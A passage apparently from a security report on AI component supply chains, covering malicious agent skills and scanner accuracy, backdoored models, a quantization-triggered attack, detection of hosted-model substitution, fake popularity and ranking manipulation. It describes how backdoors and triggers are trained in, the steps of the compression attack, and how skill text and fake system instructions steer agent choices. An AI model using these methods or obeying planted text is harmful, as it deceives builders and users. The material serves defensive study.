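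If the registry in the example blocked every flagged skill, it would remove 61 harmless skills for each malicious one. As with model files, automatic blocking needs stronger evidence, such as a theft observed in an isolated test. The registry can hold a new release while it gathers that evidence.

Mistaken warning labels do less harm, but labels lose their value when too many skills have them. ClawScan rated more than a third of ClawHub's skills suspicious in May. Users who see the same label that often will probably learn to ignore it, even on the few skills that would steal from them.

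A warning is more useful if it describes what the skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assessed capabilities and malicious intent separately for 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. About 70% of the skills had at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or reading files, while 5.4% received a suspicious or malicious verdict. Of the 1,621 skills that could do the most damage, 1,306 received a benign verdict. A user could reasonably reject many of those 1,306 without accusing the publisher of anything, for example because a note-taking skill has no need for passwords.

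Registries should also be careful about what they promise when a scan finds nothing. Pandey and colleagues read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts and found no missed threats, but this result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%. At that upper limit, the system would have missed roughly 125 threats among the 5,971 skills with benign verdicts, compared with the 338 skills it flagged. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 16% of the verdicts changed, mostly for skills close to the threshold. A page that shows a scan result should therefore give the date and the scanner's version.

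Human review is fairly manageable despite the many false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking 12,305 flagged skills would take about 2,050 hours, or a year's work for one person. Sudden growth is harder to handle. Xiong and Zhang report that 26,229 of the listings visible on ClawHub in June dated from March. If the same share of those were flagged, reviewers would have had about 5,000 skills to check, enough to occupy five people full time for a month.

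Attackers often publish many skills from one account, so when reviewers confirm that one skill is bad, they should move the account's other skills to the front of the queue. They should also read a random sample of unflagged skills. Otherwise, they will never see the 127 malicious skills that the scanner missed in the example, and the registry will be unable to estimate how many the scanner misses.

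### Newer detectors and unfamiliar skills

Some detectors score much better, but this may only be because the test skills resembled the training skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones, combined from 11 public collections.

One of the detectors learned only which words were typical of malicious skills. When the benchmark was split at random into training and test skills, it flagged 9.4% of the benign test skills. When three whole collections were kept out of the training data instead, it flagged 62.4%, although it still found 95.6% of the malicious skills. It seems to have learned what benign skills looked like in the collections it was trained on and treated most others as malicious.

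In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the same benchmark and compared it with larger general-purpose models. When tested on new kinds of attack, their model detected 95.6% of the attacks and flagged 3.3% of benign skills, but those benign skills came from collections it had seen in training. It flagged 36.0% of benign skills from collections it had not seen.

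The table shows the results on unseen collections and what they would mean for the example registry with 325 malicious skills:

| Detector | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged | Caught, of 325 | False alarms, of 64,675 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based detector | 95.6% | 62.4% | 311 | about 40,400 | 0.8% |
| SkillScreen | 97.3% | 36.0% | 316 | about 23,300 | 1.3% |
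| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 60.4% | 2.2% | 196 | about 1,400 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 without examples | 42.8% | 0.9% | 139 | about 580 | 19% |

GPT-5.5 is the better choice if reviewers have little time, and giving it eight labelled examples seems worth the extra false alarms. SkillScreen suits a registry that aims to catch almost every bad skill and has a second check for flagged skills. SkillScreen can also run on a registry's own hardware, whereas GPT-5.5 cost between $4.30 and $8.80 per 1,000 skills. Newer general-purpose models may do better than GPT-5.5.

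One of the unseen collections shows why SkillScreen raised so many false alarms. It contained 90 benign and 90 malicious skills made from the same template, with only the commands changed. A benign skill might show free disk space, for example, while its malicious counterpart deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 180, but GPT-5.5 flagged none of the benign ones. The benign test skills came from only two collections, so the false-alarm rate for another registry could be well above or below 36.0%.

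SkillScreen also reads only a skill's main text file. When Huang and colleagues moved the commands in 200 malicious skills into separate scripts and made the remaining text neutral, the share SkillScreen detected fell from 96.6% to 67.5%. A registry that uses a text-only detector therefore needs another check for scripts.

Published detection rates for the same scanner can differ widely. Cisco's scanner found 2.5% of the malicious skills from unseen collections in *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang and colleagues), but 91% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026). *MaliciousSkillBench* gave the scanner only the main text file and counted only high or critical alerts, whereas *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert, whatever its severity. The scanner flagged 1.1% of benign skills under the stricter rule and 55% under the looser one. The test skills also differed,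 but a detection rate means little without the alert threshold and the false-alarm rate.

Truong-Le and colleagues wanted to know whether running a skill would reduce false alarms. In their system, an agent tries out the skill for up to five minutes in a sandbox that blocks and records dangerous actions. A language model then judges the skill from its text, the results of static analysis and the records from the sandbox. They tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills:

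| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills missed, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 26 | 21 |
| Text and static analysis | 52 | 3 |
| Text and sandbox records | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Sandbox records reduced both kinds of error, probably because they show whether a suspicious-looking instruction leads to a suspicious action. Static analysis without them made the model too reluctant to flag skills. The sample was small, so the full system's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. The test skills also came from the same sources as those used to develop the system, so the researchers did not test it on unfamiliar skills, where the other detectors struggled.

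If the full system performed equally well on the 12,305 flagged skills in the example, it would reduce them to about 1,180, of which 14% would be malicious. Reviewers could check those in around 200 hours, but this second scan would miss about 30 of the 198 malicious skills that the first had caught. The estimate is optimistic because the second scan may misclassify many of the same skills as the first.

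Zhao and colleagues came closest to a field test. Their scanner translates a skill's instructions into program-like steps and connects them to its scripts, so it can follow a file from an instruction to "back it up" to the script that sends it to a stranger's server. It found 2,473 candidates on ClawHub, of which 627, about one in four, were confirmed as malicious. However, 552 of those came from just two publishers. Excluding them, 4% of candidates (75 of 1,921) were malicious, which is probably a better guide to what reviewers would face when no large campaign is under way.

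A registry can improve on the published detectors by using its own harmless skills, which the benchmarks lack. It could ask reviewers to label a few hundred recent uploads, including some that no scanner flagged, and use the labels to choose the detection threshold. It would need to repeat this as publishers' habits change, and keep some of the labelled skills out of training to measure the false-alarm rate accurately.

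## Checking that a model behaves as its seller says

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads a skill, so a builder has to judge the model by its behaviour and decide how much testing is enough before giving it real work. The danger with a downloaded model is that the tests may not trigger some of its behaviour. If the model is hosted, the builder also can't be sure that the answers came from the advertised model.

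### Why tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights, so even a safetensors file can contain one. The attacker takes a good model and trains it further on ordinary examples mixed with some that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns to give that answer when the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. A malware scanner finds nothing because the file contains only normal weights.

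Suppose an attacker has made a model give a bad answer only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and the trigger appears in one of every million prompts. A single random test misses it with probability 0.999999, so 10,000 tests all miss it with probability 0.999999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.99. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and would then have to notice one bad answer among 3 million. The attacker chooses the trigger and can make it rarer with no extra effort.

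Some publishers share their training data, but checking it is of limited help. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in small models that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*).

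### Searching for the trigger

Some detectors look for traces left by poisoned training instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up. A model tends to memorise some of its poisoned examples, so Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets the model write freely and searches the output for possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a less predictable backdoor that made them write insecure code.

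Memorised examples don't always appear in a model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. This kind of trigger is a manner of speaking, whereas the Microsoft scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases.

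*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. A formula applied to the weights ranks every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But in eight models trained to evade the formula, other tokens ranked above the trigger.

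Two other detectors examine adapters. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks image-generator adapters for backdoors and tries to identify the trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors a language model while it runs and rejects prompts that seem to activate a backdoor.

| Detector | Tested on | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 models (87.8%) | 0 of 13 models |
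| TokenScanner | Image-model adapters, seven attack settings | 96.55% of adapters | 10.95% of adapters |
| LoRAScan | 12,475 prompts with a trigger and 12,475 without | 98.49% of prompts | 3.41% of prompts |

If 10 of 10,000 adapters had backdoors, TokenScanner would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 1,090 good ones, which is far too many to block. But its top five candidates for the trigger word included the right one for 99.40% of the backdoored adapters. A reviewer can therefore check a flag by typing in five words and seeing whether the images change, which is much less work than investigating a warning that doesn't suggest a trigger.

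Because LoRAScan's error rate applies to every prompt, a firm that processes 200 invoices a day would see it reject about seven harmless ones. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead detects backdoors by the unusually steady confidence with which a backdoored model produces its planted answer. In LoRAScan's comparison, ConfGuard did well against backdoors that make a model refuse requests, but poorly against those that remove its safeguards or make its answers negative.

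The largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so results from models with up to 14 billion are weak evidence about them. A builder gets more protection from downloading the weights from the original developer and checking the hash, because then only the developer could have planted a backdoor.

### A model that turns harmful when compressed

Even the original weights can pass every test and still be dangerous if the builder runs a compressed copy. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, made models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once someone converts them to compressed GGUF files. The attack has four steps:

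1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker compresses a copy and records how far each weight moves. If compression rounded to the nearest tenth, for example, a weight of 0.26 would become 0.3, and so would every value between 0.26 and 0.3.
3. The attacker retrains the full-precision model to behave well, but lets each weight move only within its recorded range.
4. The attacker publishes the well-behaved model. When someone compresses it, most weights round to the same values as before, and the misbehaviour returns.

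GGUF's usual method adjusts the scale of each block of weights to reduce the overall error, so the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges as they could with plain rounding. Egashira and colleagues used approximate ranges and froze the 18–25% of weights that most affect the scale, and the attack still worked.

They altered Llama 3.1 8B in three ways, each time targeting nine levels of GGUF compression at once:

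| Behaviour measured | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, compressed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3–44.4% | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% | 85.0 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% | 30.1 points |

At full precision, the model altered to write insecure code was safer than the original, so it would have ranked higher on a security benchmark. An honest person with a good reputation could then compress such a model and put a valid signature on the resulting harmful file.

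This attack has no rare trigger, so a builder can find the problem by testing the compressed file. Even if only 23.9% of answers mentioned McDonald's, the chance of seeing none in 20 answers would be less than 1%. Insecure code is harder to notice, and the researchers used an automated code checker to find it. An attacker could presumably combine the method with a rare trigger, and a short test would then miss the problem.

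Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression also removed the harm, but the right amount depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored the original level of code security, while 0.001 began to damage the model's general ability. Qwen2.5 3B needed 0.001. A registry would have to find the right amount for each model by experiment, so comparing the behaviour of the two versions is probably more practical.

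### When someone else runs the model

A builder who uses a hosted model has no model file to test, and a dishonest provider may use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this occasional substitution as the hard case to detect, because most of the answers still come from the advertised model.

Honest providers of the same model also use different software, default instructions and temperature settings (which control how random the answers are), and they usually don't document these choices. A useful test has to detect a substituted model without flagging every provider whose settings differ from the tester's.

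Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the service.
2. The tester collects the same number from a trusted copy of the model.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. It then calculates *D* = *S*<sub>trusted</sub> + *S*<sub>service</sub> − 2*S*<sub>between</sub>, where the first two terms are the average counts within each group and the last is the average count between the groups.
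4. The program shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates *D*. The service fails if the real *D* is larger than nearly all the shuffled values.

For example, if answers match in 12 positions on average within each group but in 9 between the groups, *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the same model wrote both groups, *D* should be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text). In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) for four Llama models. Eleven endpoints (35%) failed, and each audit cost less than $1. Some of the answers differed from those of Meta's published weights as much as the answers of another company's model would. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one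 of the providers whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

A failed test does not identify what differs. All six third-party services tested in *Ventor-QTest* (2026) differed from the official service, but the test could not distinguish a changed model from changed precision or settings. Another innocent cause is hidden instructions, which *AgentProv* (2026) looks for by comparing the number of input tokens a provider reports with the number the auditor's message should contain. It found a surplus at nine of 75 endpoints, constant at each endpoint and ranging from one to 25 tokens.

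*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore harmless changes. With 80 requests, the test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature only 8% of the time. But it flagged the right model 61% of the time when the amount of reasoning changed. A buyer might well want to know about reduced reasoning even though it isn't substitution, because it saves the provider money and can make the answers worse.

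### What a dishonest provider can hide

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests on providers that want to avoid detection. Trained classifiers did no better than chance at telling the answers of compressed models from those of the originals. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its size, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name. When a simulated provider used a compressed model for 20% of requests, Model Equality Testing also did no better than chance.

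A provider can also recognise questions from a public benchmark and send only those to the genuine model. Builders should therefore use questions from their own work, which providers can't easily distinguish from ordinary requests.

Suppose a provider promises that its model answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly. The builder tests it on 500 such questions, and it gets 74% right. A model that was really 80% accurate would still vary by chance from test to test, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The shortfall of 6 points is about 3.4 standard errors. An 80% accurate model would score this low about once in 2,000 tests, so the builder has good reason to complain.

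That calculation treats the promised 80% as exact. If the figure came from a test on 500 other questions, it would have sampling error too, and the gap would be only about 2.3 standard errors. The builder should also run the test with the same settings the provider used, since a high temperature could lower the score.

Occasional substitution is much harder to catch. If the substitute answers 60% of the questions correctly and handles 30% of the requests, the builder would expect a score of 74%. If it handles only 10%, the expected score is 78%, and the builder would need 4,500 questions for equally strong evidence. Compression can have an even smaller effect. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, it lowered Llama 3 70B's score on a general-knowledge benchmark from 78.17% to 77.84%. Detecting that difference with the same confidence would take more than 150,000 questions. A builder may not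 care about so small a loss, but may still object to paying the full price.

### Audits of resellers and routing services

Services that resell access to commercial models, often called relays or shadow APIs, attract people who want lower prices or live where the official service is unavailable. Other services route requests to many providers of open models. The best known is OpenRouter, which also lists the provider behind each endpoint. Auditors have found far more problems among resellers:

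| Audit | What it covered | Test | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 24 endpoints at 3 resellers | A small set of questions designed to tell models apart | 11 (46%) |
| KBF, 2026 | 42 endpoints at 11 resellers | Facts at the edge of each model's knowledge | 12 (29%) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 20 resellers | 25 questions, each asked five times | 9 (45%) |
| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 endpoints on OpenRouter | 96 one-word questions, each asked four times | 4 (4%) |

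In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers. The audit of three popular resellers used fingerprinting, which compares each endpoint's answers with the typical answers of known models. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly failed 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions.

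Some of the matches are doubtful. At two resellers, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 had fingerprints that looked like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. But they scored only about 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, a score GLM-4-9B could hardly reach. Fingerprinting picks the closest model in its collection, so the endpoints may have been running an altered GPT-5 or a model missing from the collection. In either case, they did not behave like the official endpoint.

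A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee quality either. The audit identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or turned off the model's reasoning.

The incentive to cheat is strongest for expensive models. In *KBF* (2026), two Claude models accounted for 10 of the 12 flagged endpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at seven of the ten resellers that offered it, while GPT-5.4 passed everywhere.

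*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, from 20 resellers. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This is weak evidence that low prices predict such differences (*p* = 0.07), because the sample was small and the researchers did not choose it at random. The worst endpoint answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

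The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, and 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag, so passing once doesn't guarantee passing a month later. The test could also miss a good substitute. In simulations, it always detected the substitution when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a quarter of the requests for GPT-6 Astra. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, it detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

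A reseller can return correct answers and still bill incorrectly. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. At half the official price per token, a 2,000-token request with 4,200 tokens added would cost 55% more for input than the official service charges. Four resellers also returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, although none did so in the second round. A builder's own program should reject such calls rather than rely on the reseller to block them.

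In the OpenRouter audit, 92 of the 96 endpoints matched the model they advertised, a much more reassuring result. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked models to name a bird, a poet, a sound and so on in one word. Each model has habitual answers, and 40 answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20.

One of the other four mismatches was an endpoint that advertised Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. Its answers resembled Gemma's, it usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and for three test messages it billed exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. The endpoint was gone from OpenRouter by 20 October. Another mismatch was probably the right model with reasoning turned off, and the other two remain unexplained.

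The 4% rate understates how much the providers differ. Parikh's main test identifies the nearest model, so a compressed copy would normally pass. A second test compared providers of the same model with one another and flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints (23%). Most of those cases probably involved settings, such as how much the model reasons. The test questions are public, so a dishonest provider could send them to the genuine model.

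### Stronger guarantees and their cost

Black-box tests can't settle the matter, because the provider controls everything the tester sees. Three other methods give stronger evidence:

| Method | What it can establish | Whose help it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Which software and weights are running | The provider and the hardware maker | 3% lower throughput on a busy server, 15% with one request at a time |
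| Cryptographic proof | That particular weights produced an answer | The provider | Very high for large models |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the sampled answers fit the claimed model | Nobody, if the weights are open | The price of the repeated requests |

Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. It computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result with a key from the hardware maker. The buyer's program checks this statement, called an attestation, before sending a request. Cai and colleagues measured the overheads in the table in 2025, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. On a busy server, the first word of an answer also took 16% longer to arrive.

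At those costs, the main obstacle is persuading providers to offer attestation. The buyer also needs a trustworthy list of correct hashes and must trust the hardware maker. Only the developer can supply the hash for a commercial model whose weights are secret. Attestation shows which model is running but not whether it is a good one, so a backdoored model would pass if its hash were on the list.

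A cryptographic proof lets the buyer check that the agreed weights produced an answer, without having to trust the hardware. The provider sends a proof with each answer, and in some systems the buyer can check it without seeing the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. A language model uses a much larger network and makes a new prediction for every token it writes. Newer systems are faster, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a rare, valuable decision, but hardly for processing a firm's daily invoices.

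The buyer can re-run a random sample of real requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. Repeating 2% of requests adds about 2% to the bill if the trusted copy costs the same. Because the buyer chooses the sample after the provider has answered, the provider can't know which requests to answer honestly. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of the affected requests.

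A substituted answer is difficult to recognise. Cai and colleagues set models to choose the most likely word at every step, which should give the same text each time. Yet across 100 requests, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The buyer therefore has to compare many answers statistically, or use a task with a clear right answer. The invoice firm can judge a wrong account number more easily than a differently worded summary. Unless the firm runs the trusted copy itself, it would also have to show the sampled invoices to whoever does. Some networks pay validators to do this checking.

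Re-running a small sample is the best value for most builders because it needs no new technology and tests the work they care about. Attestation is worth paying for when a provider offers it and a wrong model could do serious harm.

### How model makers and routing services compare providers

The developer of an open model has its own reason to check providers, since users may blame the model when a provider runs it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes a test of how well providers reproduce Kimi K2's tool calls. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of this test for the general testing program EvalScope, sends 2,000 of Moonshot's prompts to a provider and compares the results with those from the official service.

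The program's main score measures how closely the provider's model matches the official one in when it calls a tool. If the official service calls a tool for 1,000 of the prompts and the provider's model does so for 900, with 850 prompts in common, the score, known as F1, is 2 × 850 / (1,000 + 900) ≈ 89%. The program separately checks that each call has the format the tool requires. A provider with a high score could still give worse text answers than the official service, because the program tests only tool calls.

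Moonshot later added tests of image input, long mathematical answers and complete programming tasks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that long answers reveal faults that short benchmarks miss, including damage from compression. Providers can also try a new model before its release and correct their software before users notice problems. Moonshot plans to keep a public table of results. Moonshot competes with the providers it tests, because it sells access to the same models, but anyone can repeat the published tests.

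A provider can score badly without cutting costs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, a popular program for running models. The best results required newer versions of Kimi K2's chat templates. A provider with an outdated template could have scored badly even while serving the genuine weights at full precision.

OpenRouter uses its own measurements to decide where requests go. In October 2025 it introduced Exacto, a hand-picked group of providers whose models used tools more reliably. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that sending requests to this group raised scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 10–20% compared with the usual routing. The list covered only some models, and it went out of date whenever a provider changed something.

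Its replacement, introduced in March 2026, reassesses providers about every five minutes. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, it judges them on speed, the share of tool calls that succeed, and the results of OpenRouter's own benchmarks. The system applies by default to every request that includes tools. Real requests are harder for a provider to game than a published test, and frequent checks can catch a sudden fault. But the system rewards performance and doesn't verify which model a provider is running, so a provider that substituted a different model could still rank highly if that model handled tools well.

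Requests without tools don't get this protection. On the day of Parikh's audit, ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick let OpenRouter choose the provider, and four came back with token counts that matched the endpoint serving Gemma 4. A builder can avoid this by naming a tested provider and turning off automatic switching, but requests will then fail whenever that provider is down.

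## Ranking components by downloads, ratings and reputation

Builders have time to test only a few of the components in a registry, and they tend to start near the top of the list. The registry's operator has to decide what evidence to use in ranking components, knowing that publishers can fake much of it.

### A fake at the top of the trending list

HiddenLayer reports that in May 2026 the fake OpenAI privacy filter reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern.

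The listing copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's document about the model. The main difference was that it told users to run the script that installed the password stealer. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, where the attacker could change the command without editing the repository. Besides passwords, the stealer collected login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The script failed silently on systems other than Windows. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored there.

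HiddenLayer found the code on 7 May and told Hugging Face, which removed the repository for breaking its terms of service. Six repositories under another account contained nearly the same script and had been online since 24 April. Some of the accounts that liked the fake filter also followed this second account, so fake likes can help investigators find an attacker's other work.

Nobody knows how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer believes the download count of 244,000 was almost certainly inflated, so it is not the number of victims. Account names are weaker evidence of fraud than shared network addresses or creation dates, which only Hugging Face can see. But a trending list is short enough for staff to check each new entry by hand.

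### What popularity measures on ClawHub

Fake feedback has the most influence where honest feedback is scarce. Most of ClawHub's listings have neither a star nor a comment, so a few fake stars would set a skill apart from most others. Xiong and Zhang found that only 1.72% of listings had any comments. ClawHub later stopped displaying the text of comments and showed only the counts.

Downloads are more plentiful but very unevenly distributed. The top 10% of listings received 46.93% of all downloads, and the top 1% received 21.36%. The median listing had 515 downloads.

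Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features of a listing in June, including downloads and stars, predicted whether it would still be on ClawHub in July. None did so consistently. In about 60% of comparisons between a listing that stayed and one that disappeared, the one that stayed had more downloads. Among listings created by 20 March, this was true in only about 32% of comparisons. The 60% figure was partly due to age, since older listings have had longer to collect downloads.

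This doesn't mean that popular skills are worse. Nearly all listings (97.54%) stayed up, and a publisher may withdraw a good skill for personal reasons. But the result is a reason not to build download counts into a permanent quality score, because a formula that fits one month's listings may fail on the next month's. Such a score would also give publishers more reason to inflate the numbers it used.

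### When an agent does the choosing

Some builders never look at a ranking, because their agent searches the registry and picks a skill for them. Publishers then have to get their skills selected by software that has little information about a skill beyond its text.

Many registries search by meaning. They convert the request and each skill's text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank the skills by how close their embeddings are to the request's. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tried to exploit this with 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories. They left each skill's function unchanged but added a few words to its text, about 1% of its length, to bring it closer to a search such as "travel".

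With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases. It reached the top ten of its category in 80% of cases, but with only about 20 competitors, half would have done so anyway. The effect is clearer in the top three, which 56% of altered skills reached, compared with about 15% by chance. When the words were tuned on a different embedding model, only 14–24% reached the top three. An attacker therefore does best by testing many versions against the registry's own search, and the registry can limit or watch for such testing.

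ClawHub also considers popularity. Saha and colleagues imitated its ranking with a score that adds 0.08 × log(1 + downloads) to two measures of how well the text matches the search. When they gave the altered skills 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000, the altered skills ranked above the unaltered ones in 74.14% of cases. For newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads did so 94% of the time at launch but 40% an hour later, presumably because the originals had gained downloads.

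The logarithm keeps very popular skills from dominating every search. But it also makes the first 579 downloads raise a skill's score more than the next 41,000. An attacker therefore benefits most from the first few hundred fake downloads, which are also the hardest to notice.

In another experiment, an agent had to choose between a skill and a copy that did the same thing but had one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was actively maintained or secure. Four models, including GPT-5, chose the copy in 77.6% of 8,000 trials. The agents had little other information, so such a sentence might matter less when the skills differ. Active maintenance is also a sensible reason to prefer a skill if the claim is true. A registry could show agents the date of the last update, which it has on record, and remove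 claims that it can't check.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied choices between competing sellers in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors, which had their own agents. The researchers gave some businesses descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals or text posing as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this, and GPT-4.1 mostly ignored it. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake system instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

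Even though the agents resisted false claims, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Under some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A seller in such a market gains more from replying quickly than from improving its service. A builder can reduce this bias by collecting all the offers and shuffling them before the agent sees any.

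More choice also made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the net benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market's design contributed to the drop. Still, an agent may do better with a short list, though a short list leaves more of the decision to whoever ranks the components.

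### From average ratings to EigenTrust

A plain average would rank a component with one five-star rating above another with 200 ratings averaging 4.6. The usual remedy is a prior, which treats every component as if it already had a few ordinary ratings. If these are *m* ratings with an average of *c*, a component with *n* real ratings gets

score = (*m* × *c* + sum of real ratings) / (*m* + *n*).

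With ten imaginary ratings averaging 3.5, the component with one rating scores (35 + 5) / 11 ≈ 3.64, and the established component scores (35 + 920) / 210 ≈ 4.55. But 24 fake five-star ratings would lift an unrated component to (35 + 120) / 34 ≈ 4.56, ahead of the established component. The prior adjusts for a lack of ratings, but the formula still counts fake ratings the same as honest ones.

Another approach is to give more weight to reviewers who have a good reputation themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, developed a way of doing this for file-sharing networks, where users had trouble with fake files. A registry could use it as follows:

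1. For each pair of accounts, the registry subtracts one account's bad experiences with the other from the good ones. Negative results count as zero.
2. It converts each account's results into shares that add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out more praise.
3. It passes reputation along these shares again and again until the scores settle. In each round, a fixed part, *a*, goes to a few pre-trusted accounts chosen by the operator.

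Account *i*'s new score is (1 − *a*) × Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>ji</sub>*t*<sub>j</sub> + *a* × *p*<sub>i</sub>. Here *c*<sub>ji</sub> is the share of *j*'s trust that goes to *i*, *t*<sub>j</sub> is *j*'s current score, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is *i*'s share of the pre-trust.

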